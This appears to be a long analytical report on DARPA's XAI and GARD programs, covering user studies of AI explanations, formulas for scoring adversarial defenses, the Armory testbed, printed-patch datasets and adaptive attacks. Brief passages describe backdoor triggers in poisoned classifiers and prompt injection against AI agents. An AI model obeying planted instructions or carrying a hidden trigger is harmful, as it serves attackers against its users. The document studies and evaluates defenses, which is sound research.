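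The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first saw no explanations. The second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influenced the AI. The third saw bars showing the different kinds of reward the AI expected from each choice. The fourth saw both. The design covered three of DARPA's four conditions, with two kinds of partial explanation but no separate unexplainable system.

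Each participant went through 14 of the AI's decisions, predicting each one before seeing the AI's choice and any explanation. At the end of the two-hour session, participants wrote down how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped predictions more than the maps did, but results in all four groups varied widely from one decision to the next. The study found no evidence that any group became better at predicting over time.

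The researchers concluded that no explanation was clearly best. With about 31 people per group, the experiment could have missed modest benefits from the maps or bars alone. The uneven results across decisions are harder to attribute to sample size, and they suggest that an explanation may help in some situations and not others, even within one small game. The two measures also supported somewhat different conclusions, as the psychology team had warned they might. An evaluator who counted only correct predictions would have had less reason to recommend the combined explanation.

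The team then asked whether the AI was part of the problem. It built a system that planned ahead in a game based on StarCraft II, so that people could inspect the futures the AI had considered. In a study of 22 people, those who could see these plans made 48 comments about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from those who could not. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because the first group had more to comment on.

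The most striking result came from changing how users examined the AI's decisions. The US Army developed the "after-action review" in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from an exercise by discussing what should have happened, what did happen and why. Dodge and colleagues adapted it into a set of questions for users to answer as they examined each decision. Two groups of experienced strategy-game players with no background in AI then looked for ten flaws in the AI's reasoning. Both groups had the same explanations, but only one had the review questions.

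The players who answered the questions reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a larger share of the ten real flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct, which suggests they were not simply readier to complain. Everyone had the explanations, so the comparison tests only the review process. The result supports the idea that people need help using explanations, and it suggests that testing explanations alone may underestimate how useful they could be in a workplace with good procedures.

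### Radiologists predicting a diagnosis

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), Folke, Yang and colleagues at Rutgers tested explanations of an AI that diagnoses a collapsed lung from chest X-rays. They recruited seven radiology residents and one medical student.

Their method, called Bayesian Teaching, treats an explanation as a lesson. The system chooses a few training images that would lead a learner to the same diagnosis as the AI. In simplified form, the rule is

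P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

Here Θ is the AI's diagnosis and D is a possible set of example images. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who had seen only those examples would reach the AI's diagnosis, and P(D) is any prior preference for some sets over others. Every set had to contain four images: a correct positive diagnosis, a correct negative one, a false alarm and a missed case. The researchers sampled 10,000 sets and chose one that made the learner almost certain to agree with the AI. The learner was a computer program, so the method assumes that examples that teach the program will also teach a doctor.

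The participants first diagnosed an X-ray themselves. They then studied the four examples, each with a saliency map, and a map for the X-ray itself, and predicted the AI's diagnosis. On average they predicted six of eight diagnoses correctly, compared with four for guessing, and nobody got fewer than five. The researchers had picked the eight images so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four, so a doctor could not succeed just by assuming that the AI was always right. Folke and colleagues also found that participants could predict the AI better than their own diagnoses alone would explain.

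The maps may have made this task too easy. They showed the AI's estimated probability that each pixel showed a collapsed lung, and the AI based its diagnosis on those estimates. A participant who saw a large bright area could therefore infer that the AI had diagnosed a collapsed lung without learning anything about how it would diagnose another patient. All the participants also saw explanations during the prediction task, so the experiment cannot establish how much the explanations helped.

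In a separate task, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for use on similar images. They were more likely to certify it when its diagnosis was right, which Folke and colleagues interpreted as appropriate trust. However, participants could partly diagnose the condition themselves, so they might have approved the AI whenever it agreed with them. Every version of the task also included at least a saliency map. The study is promising and tested the right kind of user, but showing that the method improves trust would require a group without explanations and many more than eight participants.

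### Explanation methods used to correct or inspect a model

Some XAI teams found uses for their methods that did not depend on a user's understanding. Berkeley's team included researchers at Boston University, who worked on distinguishing similar kinds of birds, dogs and aircraft. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) started from the observation that when a classifier gets such an image wrong, the right answer is often among its next few choices.

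Their system takes the classifier's leading candidates and finds the part of the image that best supports each one. It then blanks out that part and looks for the next best, repeating this once more to collect three pieces of evidence. A second neural network, trained on the most telling parts of images that the classifier had identified correctly, assesses the evidence. The system adds up the results for each candidate, giving a weight of 0.4 to the original classifier and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the three pieces of evidence. In one example, the classifier mistook a yellow-breasted chat for a yellow-throated vireo, and the evidence check pointed to the right species.

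On a set of 200 bird species, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% when the system reconsidered its top three candidates, and to 85.4% when it reconsidered the top five. The rise to 85.0% is about 160 more correct answers on roughly 6,000 test images, or 15% fewer errors. Turek also reported that accuracy rose from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

These results can be checked against known correct labels, so they are easier to verify than those of a user study. They are also evidence against the idea that work on explanation has to reduce accuracy. But no users took part, so the improvement does not show that the highlighted parts would help anyone identify a bird. The method also treats evidence as good if it resembles the evidence behind earlier correct decisions. If the classifier had learned to recognize a seabird partly by the water behind it, the second network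 could learn to count the water as good evidence.

Carnegie Mellon's work on sabotaged classifiers did involve people. In a "backdoor" attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of a model's training images. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an image, then gives the answer the attacker wanted. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a way for a person to find other patterns that have the same effect, without seeing the training data or knowing the original trigger.

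In a user study, people using this method could easily tell that a classifier had been poisoned. The finding is also bad for anyone who uses such a model, because outsiders as well as the original attacker can exploit the backdoor. DARPA worked on this problem with TrojAI, an Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) program on detecting sabotaged models. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Turek reported that, as of September 2020, a person using the XAI tool outperformed the available automated detectors. He suggested that automated systems pick out suspicious models and people make the final decision.

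His comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the tool and how much from the person. A third group inspecting the same models without the tool would have settled that. The task is otherwise well suited to evaluation, because the tester knows which models are poisoned and can count the user's mistakes.

### Whether the results can be compared

The radiologists' six correct predictions out of eight cannot be compared with the Oregon State players' predictions, because a radiologist had two possible answers and a player had four. The participants also differed in expertise and in what they saw before answering. Comparing each team's improvement over its own group that saw no explanations would still leave differences in difficulty, and the Rutgers study had no such group.

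The psychology team accepted this variety on principle, because Hoffman and colleagues argued that what counts as an explanation depends on what the user needs, already knows and wants to achieve. A radiologist may want to know whether to believe one diagnosis, while someone checking a model for sabotage wants to know whether it has any hidden weakness. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the other, so a single ranking of all 11 teams would have had little meaning.

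This argument is right about a single ranking, but it does not justify testing each method on a different task. To learn how much usefulness depends on the task, researchers have to test several explanations on the same set of tasks.

Hoffman and colleagues proposed a partial solution to the problem of comparing systems that do different jobs. The evaluator would set a standard of satisfactory performance for each task and count how many practice cases users need to reach it. If users need 20 cases with explanations and 40 without, the explanations have halved the training. The researchers thought this could put different systems on a "level playing field", although someone would still have to make the standards equally demanding.

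Even without a common scale, researchers can build on a study if they know exactly how it was done. Mueller and colleagues urged AI researchers to report their participants, instructions, procedures, measures and control conditions, as experimental psychologists do. With those details, another laboratory could repeat the Oregon State game with a new kind of explanation, or give the Rutgers X-rays to a group of doctors who see no explanations.

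## Scoring a defense against attack

GARD's tests, unlike XAI's, had known correct answers, so the evaluator could score a defense by counting how many the model got right. Choosing a baseline for that count was harder. A defended model that classifies 60% of attacked images correctly has done well if it would have scored 10% without the defense, and badly if it would have scored 65%.

In the GARD solicitation, DARPA built its scores from four accuracies. The numbers here are an invented example.

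| Symbol | Under attack? | Defense | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | No | None | 0.90 |
| P | Yes | None | 0.10 |
| B | Yes | A standard, published one | 0.50 |
| M | Yes | The team's new one | 0.60 |

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that a new defense recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

In the example, the attack lowers the model's accuracy by 80 percentage points and the defense recovers 50 of them, so DFOM is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. A defense that recovers none of the lost accuracy scores 0, and one that recovers all of it scores 1.

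The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defense with the standard one:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Here the ratio is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, so the new defense recovers a quarter more accuracy than the standard one. DARPA suggested "the Madry defense", a form of adversarial training, as the standard.

DARPA expected DFOM to vary with how defensible a scenario was. It considered DIBD better for comparing results across scenarios, because the standard defense would face the same difficulties as the new one. This comparison works only if the standard defense suits every scenario about equally well. If it does not cover stickers, for example, even a mediocre sticker defense could get a good DIBD.

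The solicitation also defined M − P as the effectiveness of the new defense, N − P as the effectiveness of the attack, and N − M as the "net defense effectiveness". N − M is the loss of accuracy that remains with the defense in place, 30 points in the example, so a lower number is better, although DARPA described it as the accuracy that the defense restores. DARPA warned that this quantity "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". If an attack lowers accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.88, a defense that does nothing leaves a loss of two points. DFOM cannot be gamed this way, because a defense that does nothing scores 0 however weak the attack is.

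### DARPA's targets

In each phase, a defense had to exceed a DFOM target, which was the same for every type of input, and a DIBD target, which varied by input type.

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The example defense easily meets the Phase 1 image target for DFOM but narrowly misses the one for DIBD. If the evaluator uses a weaker attack, so that P is 0.50, B is 0.70 and M is 0.80, DFOM rises to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and DIBD to 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The same defense then passes both Phase 1 targets, and even the Phase 2 target for DFOM. Dividing by the accuracy lost adjusts for how much damage the attack does, but a defense may recover a larger share of mild damage than of severe damage, so the targets mean little unless the strength of the attack is fixed.

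The two scores are also more closely related than the table suggests. Dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD formula by N − P gives

DIBD = [(M − P) / (N − P)] / [(B − P) / (N − P)]

This is the new defense's DFOM divided by the standard defense's DFOM. In the original example, that is 0.625 / 0.5 = 1.25.

A defense's DFOM cannot exceed 1 unless the defended model is more accurate under attack than the undefended model was without an attack. With a DFOM of at most 1, a defense's DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the standard defense's DFOM. A DIBD of more than 100 therefore requires a standard defense that recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. If the standard defense recovers 2%, a new defense that restores all of the lost accuracy gets a DIBD of 50 and fails.

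In setting the Phase 3 targets for sound and video, DARPA thus assumed that the standard defense would be almost useless. This was understandable in 2019, when DARPA found no physical attacks or defenses for audio in the literature. But it made the targets depend heavily on the standard defense being weak. If researchers elsewhere had found a decent audio defense and the evaluator had adopted it as the standard, every GARD team would have been further from its target, even if its own defense was no worse.

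DARPA knew that the scores would vary with the choice of test inputs, so it wanted them presented as histograms. It also required the targets for a given attack to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. Read strictly, this means a defense has to beat the target in 90% of samples, but it could also mean that the target only has to be below the 90th-percentile score, which requires beating it in just 10% of samples.

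The difference matters in small tests. Suppose DFOM varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.06, which is about what chance variation in M would produce in samples of 100 images if N is 0.90 and P is 0.10. To meet the Phase 1 target of 0.3, a defense would need an average DFOM of about 0.38 on the strict reading, but only 0.22 on the lenient one. The strict reading fits better with a program about guarantees, but DARPA's wording does not settle which reading is correct.

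### The formulas applied to GARD's own testbed

Armory, the testbed software developed for GARD, came with results for standard defenses, which show how the two scores would have worked. Armory's documentation page *Scenarios* covers a system that sorts overhead images into 45 types of scene. The standard defense was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image and may discard an attacker's alterations with it. It is much simpler than the adversarial training DARPA had suggested.

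Without an attack, the undefended model classified 93% of the images correctly. Adding one faint pattern to all the images reduced this to 6%, and compression raised it to 40%. Compression recovered 34 of the 87 lost points, a DFOM of 0.39. Exceeding the Phase 3 image target of 3 for DIBD would be impossible here, because a new defense would have to recover more than 102 points, which would put its accuracy above 108%.

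A visible patch reduced accuracy to 23%, and compression reduced it further, to 21%, so B − P is negative. A good defense that raised accuracy to 80% would get a DIBD of −28.5, while a harmful one that lowered it to 16% would get 3.5 and beat the Phase 3 target. DIBD alone would therefore rank the harmful defense above the good one, though an evaluator who also checked DFOM would see that the harmful defense scored −0.1.

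In Armory's video tests, DIBD can depend greatly on the attack, even when the data and the standard defense stay the same. The undefended classifier recognized the action in 92 of 100 videos. Armory listed 15 versions of several attacks, with video compression as the standard defense. The table gives six of them, with the highest DIBD a new defense could get by restoring accuracy to the original 92%.

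| Attack | P | B | Share of the loss recovered by compression | Highest DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the most influential frames | 0.00 | 0.81 | 88% | 1.1 |
| Larger changes to those frames | 0.00 | 0.23 | 25% | 4 |
| Altered border, 10% of the picture | 0.00 | 0.03 | 3% | 31 |
| Altered border, 15% of the picture | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1% | 92 |
| Altered border, 20% of the picture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | Undefined |
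| Altered patch, 10% of the picture | 0.02 | 0.01 | −1% | No useful value |

In the first row, a team that completely defeated the attack would miss even the Phase 1 target of 1.3. No team could have met the Phase 3 target, a DIBD above 100, in any of the 15 tests. The highest possible score was exactly 100, for classifying every video correctly under the 15% border attack. Compression had corrected the classification of only one video in that test, and if it had corrected two, the DIBD of every new defense would have halved.

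Compression did nothing or made matters worse in five of the 15 video tests. In all six tests on a classifier that combined radar and optical satellite images, accuracy fell from 58.3% to zero with or without compression. In speech recognition, MP3 compression raised the word error rate in six tests and lowered it slightly in three. Armory had no result for the other nine, because the attack and defense software did not work together or because nobody had recorded one. Dividing by the standard defense's improvement was a poor choice because that improvement was so often zero or negative.

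### What GARD published instead

Armory's published results give scores with and without the attack, and with and without the standard defense. They do not give DFOM or DIBD, though anyone can calculate the standard defense's DFOM from them. Armory's *Measurement Overview* lists dozens of built-in measures, but not DFOM or DIBD. Several scenarios mention "derivative metrics" alongside the primary ones, which suggests that the developers were at least thinking of derived scores like these. The government evaluator may have used DFOM and DIBD in private reviews, but the Armory results do not show whether any team met DARPA's targets.

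Publishing the separate numbers was useful because an attack can damage an object detector in several ways, and a single ratio doesn't show which one occurred. In one of Armory's simulated street scenes, a small patch raised the number of nonexistent objects an undefended detector reported from 0.8 to 7.6 per image. The share of real objects it found fell only slightly, from 57% to 54%. Mean average precision, the standard summary score for object detection, fell from 0.43 to 0.19. Someone designing a self-driving car would want to know that the problem was phantom objects rather than missed pedestrians, because the two call for different safeguards. The test used only ten images, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

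By the later rounds, the measures differed considerably between tasks. A revised edition of Armory's *Scenarios* uses a tracking score that combines how well a system detects pedestrians with how well it follows each one from frame to frame. For speech, it adds a check on whether the altered transcript contradicts the original, since an attacker can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing one word. These measures are more informative about each task but make it harder to set one target for the whole program.

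### What DFOM and DIBD leave out

Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the defense in the first example also lowers accuracy on clean images from 90% to 80%. If a fraction *q* of images are under attack, the undefended model's average accuracy is 0.90 − 0.80*q*, and the defended model's is 0.80 − 0.20*q*. The defense improves the average only if *q* is greater than 1/6. An owner who expects fewer attacks might still want the defense if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake. DFOM and DIBD don't account for how often attacks happen or how much harm they do.

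In Armory's tests on satellite images, JPEG compression, used as a defense, lowered an object detector's mean average precision from 0.284 to 0.232 when nobody was attacking it. Readers could see this drop because Armory published results on unattacked images with the defense switched on, which was an improvement on the four accuracies in the solicitation.

Researchers who defend AI agents now face the same problem. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in web pages or email that an agent may read. *AgentArmor* (2025) presents a defense that stops the agent's whole run when it detects such an attack. A defense that stopped every run would block every attack, so the evaluation also counts how many legitimate tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

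The scores also leave out the computing time and energy a defense needs. DARPA planned to record these separately, for both training and use, and acknowledged that a defense could exceed its targets and still require too much of either to be practical. For defenses that detect attacks, it also wanted separate counts of false alarms and missed attacks. The priority of these measures could vary by scenario, which is sensible, but it means the two headline scores alone would not decide which defense was best.

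The most serious omission is attacks that nobody tested. Suppose a defense has a DFOM of 0.9 against four attacks and 0 against a fifth. Its average is 0.72, just above the Phase 2 target, but an attacker who finds the fifth attack can use it every time. DARPA's percentile rule does not help, because it accounts for chance in which inputs are sampled, and attackers don't choose their attacks by chance. The lowest score across the attacks would indicate security better than the average does. Even the lowest score would not measure resistance to an untested sixth attack, and training a model to resist one kind of alteration can make it more vulnerable to another.

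A test can also give the defense too much help. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails for language models, kept the attack, prompts, defense and judge the same and changed only the text that the defense could read during scoring. Depending on that text, the defense had a statistically significant benefit in three of four cases or in none. A stronger attack would not have revealed the problem. An evaluator using DFOM would similarly have to decide what a patch defense may know, such as the size of the patch, before M could be interpreted.

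### Robust accuracy

DFOM and DIBD were unusual in combining several accuracies into one ratio. Some researchers outside GARD used only the difference M − P. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a comparison of recent defenses, calls this difference "defense accuracy improvement" and explains that how good an improvement is depends on the undefended model's accuracy under attack. If that model still gets 85% of attacked images right, an improvement of 10 points may be good. If the model gets only 40% right, the defense should add at least 25 points, so that the attack fails more often than it succeeds. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a survey of attacks on models that analyze networks of connected items, lists the same difference as "robustness merit".

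Researchers more commonly report robust accuracy, which is M for an attacker limited to a fixed amount of change, such as a maximum change to each pixel. They usually give the model's clean accuracy next to it. Neither number depends on a standard defense, so this avoids the problems of dividing by B − P, and readers can see how much accuracy the defense loses on ordinary inputs.

The *Glossary* of HEART, a software library for testing robustness, defines robust accuracy as the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly under attack, and adversarial accuracy as the same share among only the inputs it classified correctly before the attack. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and only 600 of those stay right under attack, its robust accuracy is 60% but its adversarial accuracy is 67%.

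Robust accuracy also helps show how ambitious DARPA's image targets were. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, reproduced on his website a leaderboard of image defenses. The top method, from 2023, had a clean accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07% against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Its DFOM would be at most 71.07 / 93.27 = 0.76, even if the attack would have reduced an undefended model's accuracy to zero and the defended model's own clean accuracy were used as N. This is above the Phase 2 target of 0.7 but well below the 0.95 DARPA wanted by the end of Phase 3. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard's test differed from GARD's scenarios.

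Scoring a defense at a single limit on attack strength can hide a sudden collapse in accuracy just beyond that limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) instead used curves that show how accuracy changes as the attack gets stronger. It also criticized an earlier testing platform for attacking defended models with examples made to fool undefended ones. Armory's early results for JPEG compression on overhead images had the same weakness, so their 40% accuracy may overstate how well compression works against an attacker who knows about it. If the evaluator had then used a stronger attack on a team's new defense, DIBD would have been unfairly low.

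### Certified accuracy

Robust accuracy depends on how good the tester is at finding harmful alterations. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only the inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a mathematical proof rules out any successful attack within the limit. For a given model and limit,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the tested attack

Accuracy measured under attack can be too high because the tester may have missed an attack that works, while certified accuracy can be too low because the proof method may be too weak. The true figure lies between the two, so an evaluator knows it fairly precisely when they are close.

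GARD supported some of this work. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, acknowledged funding under the program's solicitation number, and *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) credits GARD by name. Levine and Feizi's method relies on the fact that a patch covers only one part of an image. The classifier looks at a narrow vertical band, votes on what the image shows, and repeats this for every position of the band. If the image is *w* pixels wide, the patch *m* pixels wide and the band *s* pixels wide, the share of votes that the patch can influence is

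Δ = (m + s − 1) / w

In an image 32 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide can affect 8 of the 32 votes cast by bands 4 pixels wide. If 25 bands vote for "stop sign" and 7 for "speed limit", "stop sign" still wins by 17 to 15 even if the attacker switches 8 votes, whatever is printed on the patch. If the vote were 24 to 8, the attacker could force a tie, so the guarantee would fail.

This is the kind of assurance GARD was named for, since it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the model has to classify 32 narrow strips instead of one whole image, so it may miss things that are obvious only in the full picture. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a different patch defense, notes that such methods often reduce clean accuracy and slow the model down. The guarantee also covers only the patch size and placement that the proof assumes, so it doesn't apply if an attacker uses two patches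 or one larger patch.

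## Running the attacks, and what the defenses withstood

In the GARD solicitation, DARPA planned two evaluations a year, a main one toward the end of each phase and a less formal one near the middle. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world, and the rest could use digital data or simulations. The evaluator would run the tests on the testbed that became Armory.

### One evaluation from start to finish

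The evaluator begins by writing a scenario. In one, dated October 2022 in Armory, a model has to find common objects in images of city streets from the driving simulator CARLA. Each image contains a green screen that the attacker may cover with a patterned patch. The screen fixes the patch's size and shape, and lighting data stored with the image let the software draw the patch roughly as it would look in print. Some versions give the model a depth image as well as a color one, and the attacker can alter both.

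The scenario also sets the measures. The evaluator computes mean average precision and counts how many real objects the model misses, how many it mislabels, and how many nonexistent objects it reports.

A team then builds its defense. For the street scenes, Armory has 31 development images and 20 separate test images, so an evaluator can check whether a defense works on images its builders didn't use. The team supplies its model and defense as code, and a configuration file specifies what Armory tests and how. The code runs inside a container, which packages it with the other programs it needs, so a defense should behave the same on the evaluator's computer as on the team's. In XAI, by contrast, DARPA planned for the systems to stay on the teams' own machines.

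With one command, Armory runs the model on clean and attacked images and saves both sets of scores. Many of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defenses. The evaluator can try a different attack by editing the configuration file, without changing the defense.

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives scores for the 20 test images, with JPEG compression as the defense. It uses two known attacks, Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch, which the developers customized for these scenes.

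| Model's input | Attack | Defense | Precision, clean | Precision, attacked | Nonexistent objects per attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Robust DPatch | None | 0.79 | 0.72 | 4.8 |
| Color | Robust DPatch | JPEG | 0.74 | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| Color | Adversarial Patch | None | 0.79 | 0.38 | 42.6 |
| Color | Adversarial Patch | JPEG | 0.74 | No result | No result |
| Color and depth | Adversarial Patch | None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 22.6 |
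| Color and depth | Adversarial Patch | JPEG | 0.89 | 0.57 | 13.7 |

Robust DPatch did little damage, and the color detector did worse with compression than without it. Adversarial Patch halved the undefended color detector's precision. Adding depth data raised precision with and without an attack, but it didn't make the detector much more resistant. The attack still lowered precision by 0.40, compared with 0.41 for color alone.

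The fourth row has no result for Adversarial Patch because that attack works by calculating how changes to the image affect the model's output, and the software for compressing the color images did not allow that calculation. Armory therefore scored the defended color detector only under the weaker attack. A reader who looked only at the completed tests might conclude that patches barely affect this system, when the stronger attack had failed to run.

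Compression did little to protect video tracking either. In Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, a patch reduced the average overlap between a pedestrian's predicted and actual position from 0.52 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compression raised it only to 0.17. These public tables cover standard defenses rather than the ones GARD's teams submitted, so they show how hard the tests were but not how well the teams did.

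### Who built the tools

When it released the tools in December 2021, DARPA (2021) credited five organizations. Two Six Technologies, a defense contractor, was responsible for Armory. IBM led the work on ART, which existed before GARD but which the program paid to improve. MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor for the US government, produced datasets and scenarios, and Google Research wrote training exercises. DARPA also named the University of Chicago but didn't specify its role.

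DARPA had planned for the government evaluator to write the scenarios. Armory used scenarios from MITRE, so the evaluator probably either delegated at least some of this work to MITRE or was MITRE itself.

In *How to secure AI systems*, a 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast episode, Bruce Draper, GARD's second program manager, described how the program's roughly 15 partners divided the work. Universities developed most of the defenses, while companies did most of the work on testing. Draper intended ART for people who build AI systems and Armory for the separate groups that test them before deployment.

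### APRICOT: printed patches in real scenes

A pattern that fools a model on a computer may stop working once someone prints it and photographs it at an angle or in poor light. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) released 1,011 photographs of printed patches in public places. They wanted to measure how dangerous such patches are in ordinary conditions and to give researchers a shared dataset for testing defenses. Such photographs cost much more to collect than digital data.

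The MITRE team designed patches to make an object detector detect an object that isn't there. A patch on a road might make a self-driving car detect another car and brake or swerve, and a person looking at the road would not know why. The team chose ten kinds of object, such as a person, a bottle and a suitcase. For each kind, they made a round and a square patch for each of three detectors, 60 patches in all. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches with their phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer took three patches, ten inches across, to at least five places and varied the distance and angle. A patch typically filled about 2% of the picture.

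The table gives the share of patches that caused a false detection, averaged over patches made for all three detectors.

| Detector under test | Any false object, digital | Any false object, printed | Intended object, digital | Intended object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

Printing and photographing the patches made them much less effective, though Braunegg and colleagues' digital patches may also have been larger in the frame. Attackers usually can't use these patches to make a detector see a particular object. Causing some kind of error is much easier, and may be all an attacker needs against a car at speed.

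DARPA lists APRICOT among GARD's products, but the volunteers took the photographs before the program's planned start in December 2019. The photographs are more fundamentally limited as a test of defenses because the patches in them cannot change. A defense that does well on APRICOT has resisted 60 patches whose designers knew nothing about that defense.

A follow-up dataset, Dynamic APRICOT, removed that limitation by replacing the printed patches with green screens, where an evaluator can digitally insert a new patch designed against each defense. This is somewhat less realistic because the new patch is never printed. According to Armory, the dataset has 15 scenes with three screen shapes, photographed from three distances, heights and angles.

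### Why a fixed list of attacks overrates a defense

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it has to beat. Researchers had good evidence that such attacks were important before GARD began. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported breaking seven of nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Many attacks rely on gradients, which indicate how small changes to an input would affect the model's output. Some defenses disrupted this information, so the usual attacks failed and the defenses looked strong, even though the model was still vulnerable.

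After that, researchers knew they should use adaptive attacks, but many did so badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 more published defenses, all of which their developers had tried to test adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that someone has to tune them to each defense.

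Tramèr and colleagues picked their 13 defenses to illustrate a range of strategies, so these counts are not failure rates for defenses in general. Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies, so the results also partly reflect the skill of a few unusually good attackers. But a real attacker may be just as skilled, and defenses outside these two studies did poorly too. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defenses to be incorrect.

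As this history shows, an automatic test harness such as Armory can rerun the attacks in its library, but a person has to study a new defense and work out where it is weak. Google's contribution to GARD, the Self-Study repository, was meant to teach this skill. It contains what DARPA called "test dummies", simple defenses that use common ideas and are known to be broken. Researchers practice by finding out why each one fails, which should make them better at judging their own defenses.

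In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) measured how much difference it makes when the attacker adapts to the defense. They tested several defenses of an object detector on 1,000 everyday photographs, each with a patch 100 pixels square. In the fixed test the attacker targeted only the detector, while in the adaptive test the attacker also took the defense into account. The last two columns give the share of lost precision that each defense recovered, which is DARPA's DFOM with precision in place of accuracy.

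| Defense | Precision, clean | Precision, fixed attack | Precision, adaptive attack | Recovered, fixed | Recovered, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | | |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 66% | 10% |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 68% | 9% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 60% | 4% |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 | 12% | 12% |
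| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 88% | 86% |

The first three defenses clean up an image before it reaches the detector. They seem to solve most of the problem under the fixed attack but do almost nothing under the adaptive one. Adversarial training scores far below JPEG compression under the fixed attack, but slightly above it once the attacker adapts. In a common task, researchers copy the methods that score well, so a test with fixed attacks would have encouraged them to copy the wrong ones.

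### The rule against new attacks

DARPA banned the development of new attacks, but it would negotiate a contract change if there were too few published attacks to support a team's work. The testbed builder had to add attacks as other researchers published them and adapt them to the scenarios, such as by making a digital attack work in the physical world.

There are good arguments for this rule. Attack research was already flourishing without DARPA, and DARPA believed the attackers were winning, so it made sense to spend the money on defenses. A known list of attacks also makes comparisons fairer, because if each team faced a different invented attack, a low score might only mean that the team's attack was harder to defend against. Draper said that all GARD research was public, so any new attack would also have been available to criminals, perhaps before anyone had a defense against it.

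A new defense has no published attack aimed at it. DARPA's provision for adapting attacks refers to adapting them to the scenario, such as by turning a digital pattern into a printed one. It does not clearly cover adapting an attack to a defense, which requires finding the weak point of one team's software. A strict reading of the rule would have left GARD with the fixed tests that earlier studies had discredited.

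The rule also discourages teams from testing their own work properly. To find out whether their defense held up, Liu and colleagues had to work out how to attack it, and they reported results for the strongest adaptive attack they found. They used known techniques, so they may have stayed within the rule. But the line between adapting a known attack and developing a new one is unclear, and a cautious contractor could have stopped well before it.

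GARD seems to have been more flexible in practice. Armory lists adaptive attacks among the conditions for its image-classification and speaker-identification scenarios. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which is about attacks, acknowledges support under GARD's solicitation number. DARPA may have negotiated an exception or interpreted the rule loosely.

The rule was a reasonable limit on what the defense teams should spend their time on, but a poor basis for an evaluation. DARPA could have kept the limit and still paid a separate group to attack each submission, with enough time to study it.

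### Segment and Complete

The last defense in the table, Segment and Complete, came from Liu and colleagues themselves, at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, and they acknowledged GARD funding for it. The defense finds a patch, blacks it out, and passes the rest of the image to the detector. First, a neural network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. An attacker may fool this network into missing some of them, so a second stage fills in the shape by covering every square that roughly matches the marked pixels. Liu and colleagues prove that the second stage will cover a square patch completely if the network gets few enough pixels wrong and the patch is a size the defense allows for.

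About three-quarters of the gain in precision under adaptive attack came from training the first stage, the patch finder, against patches designed to evade it. The undefended detector's precision was 14.4. Adding a patch finder trained only on ready-made attacks raised it to 18.7, training the finder against evasive patches raised it to 40.5, and filling in the patch's shape brought it to 44.0. On overhead images, the complete defense raised precision from 5.3 to 22.1, compared with 27.2 when there was no attack.

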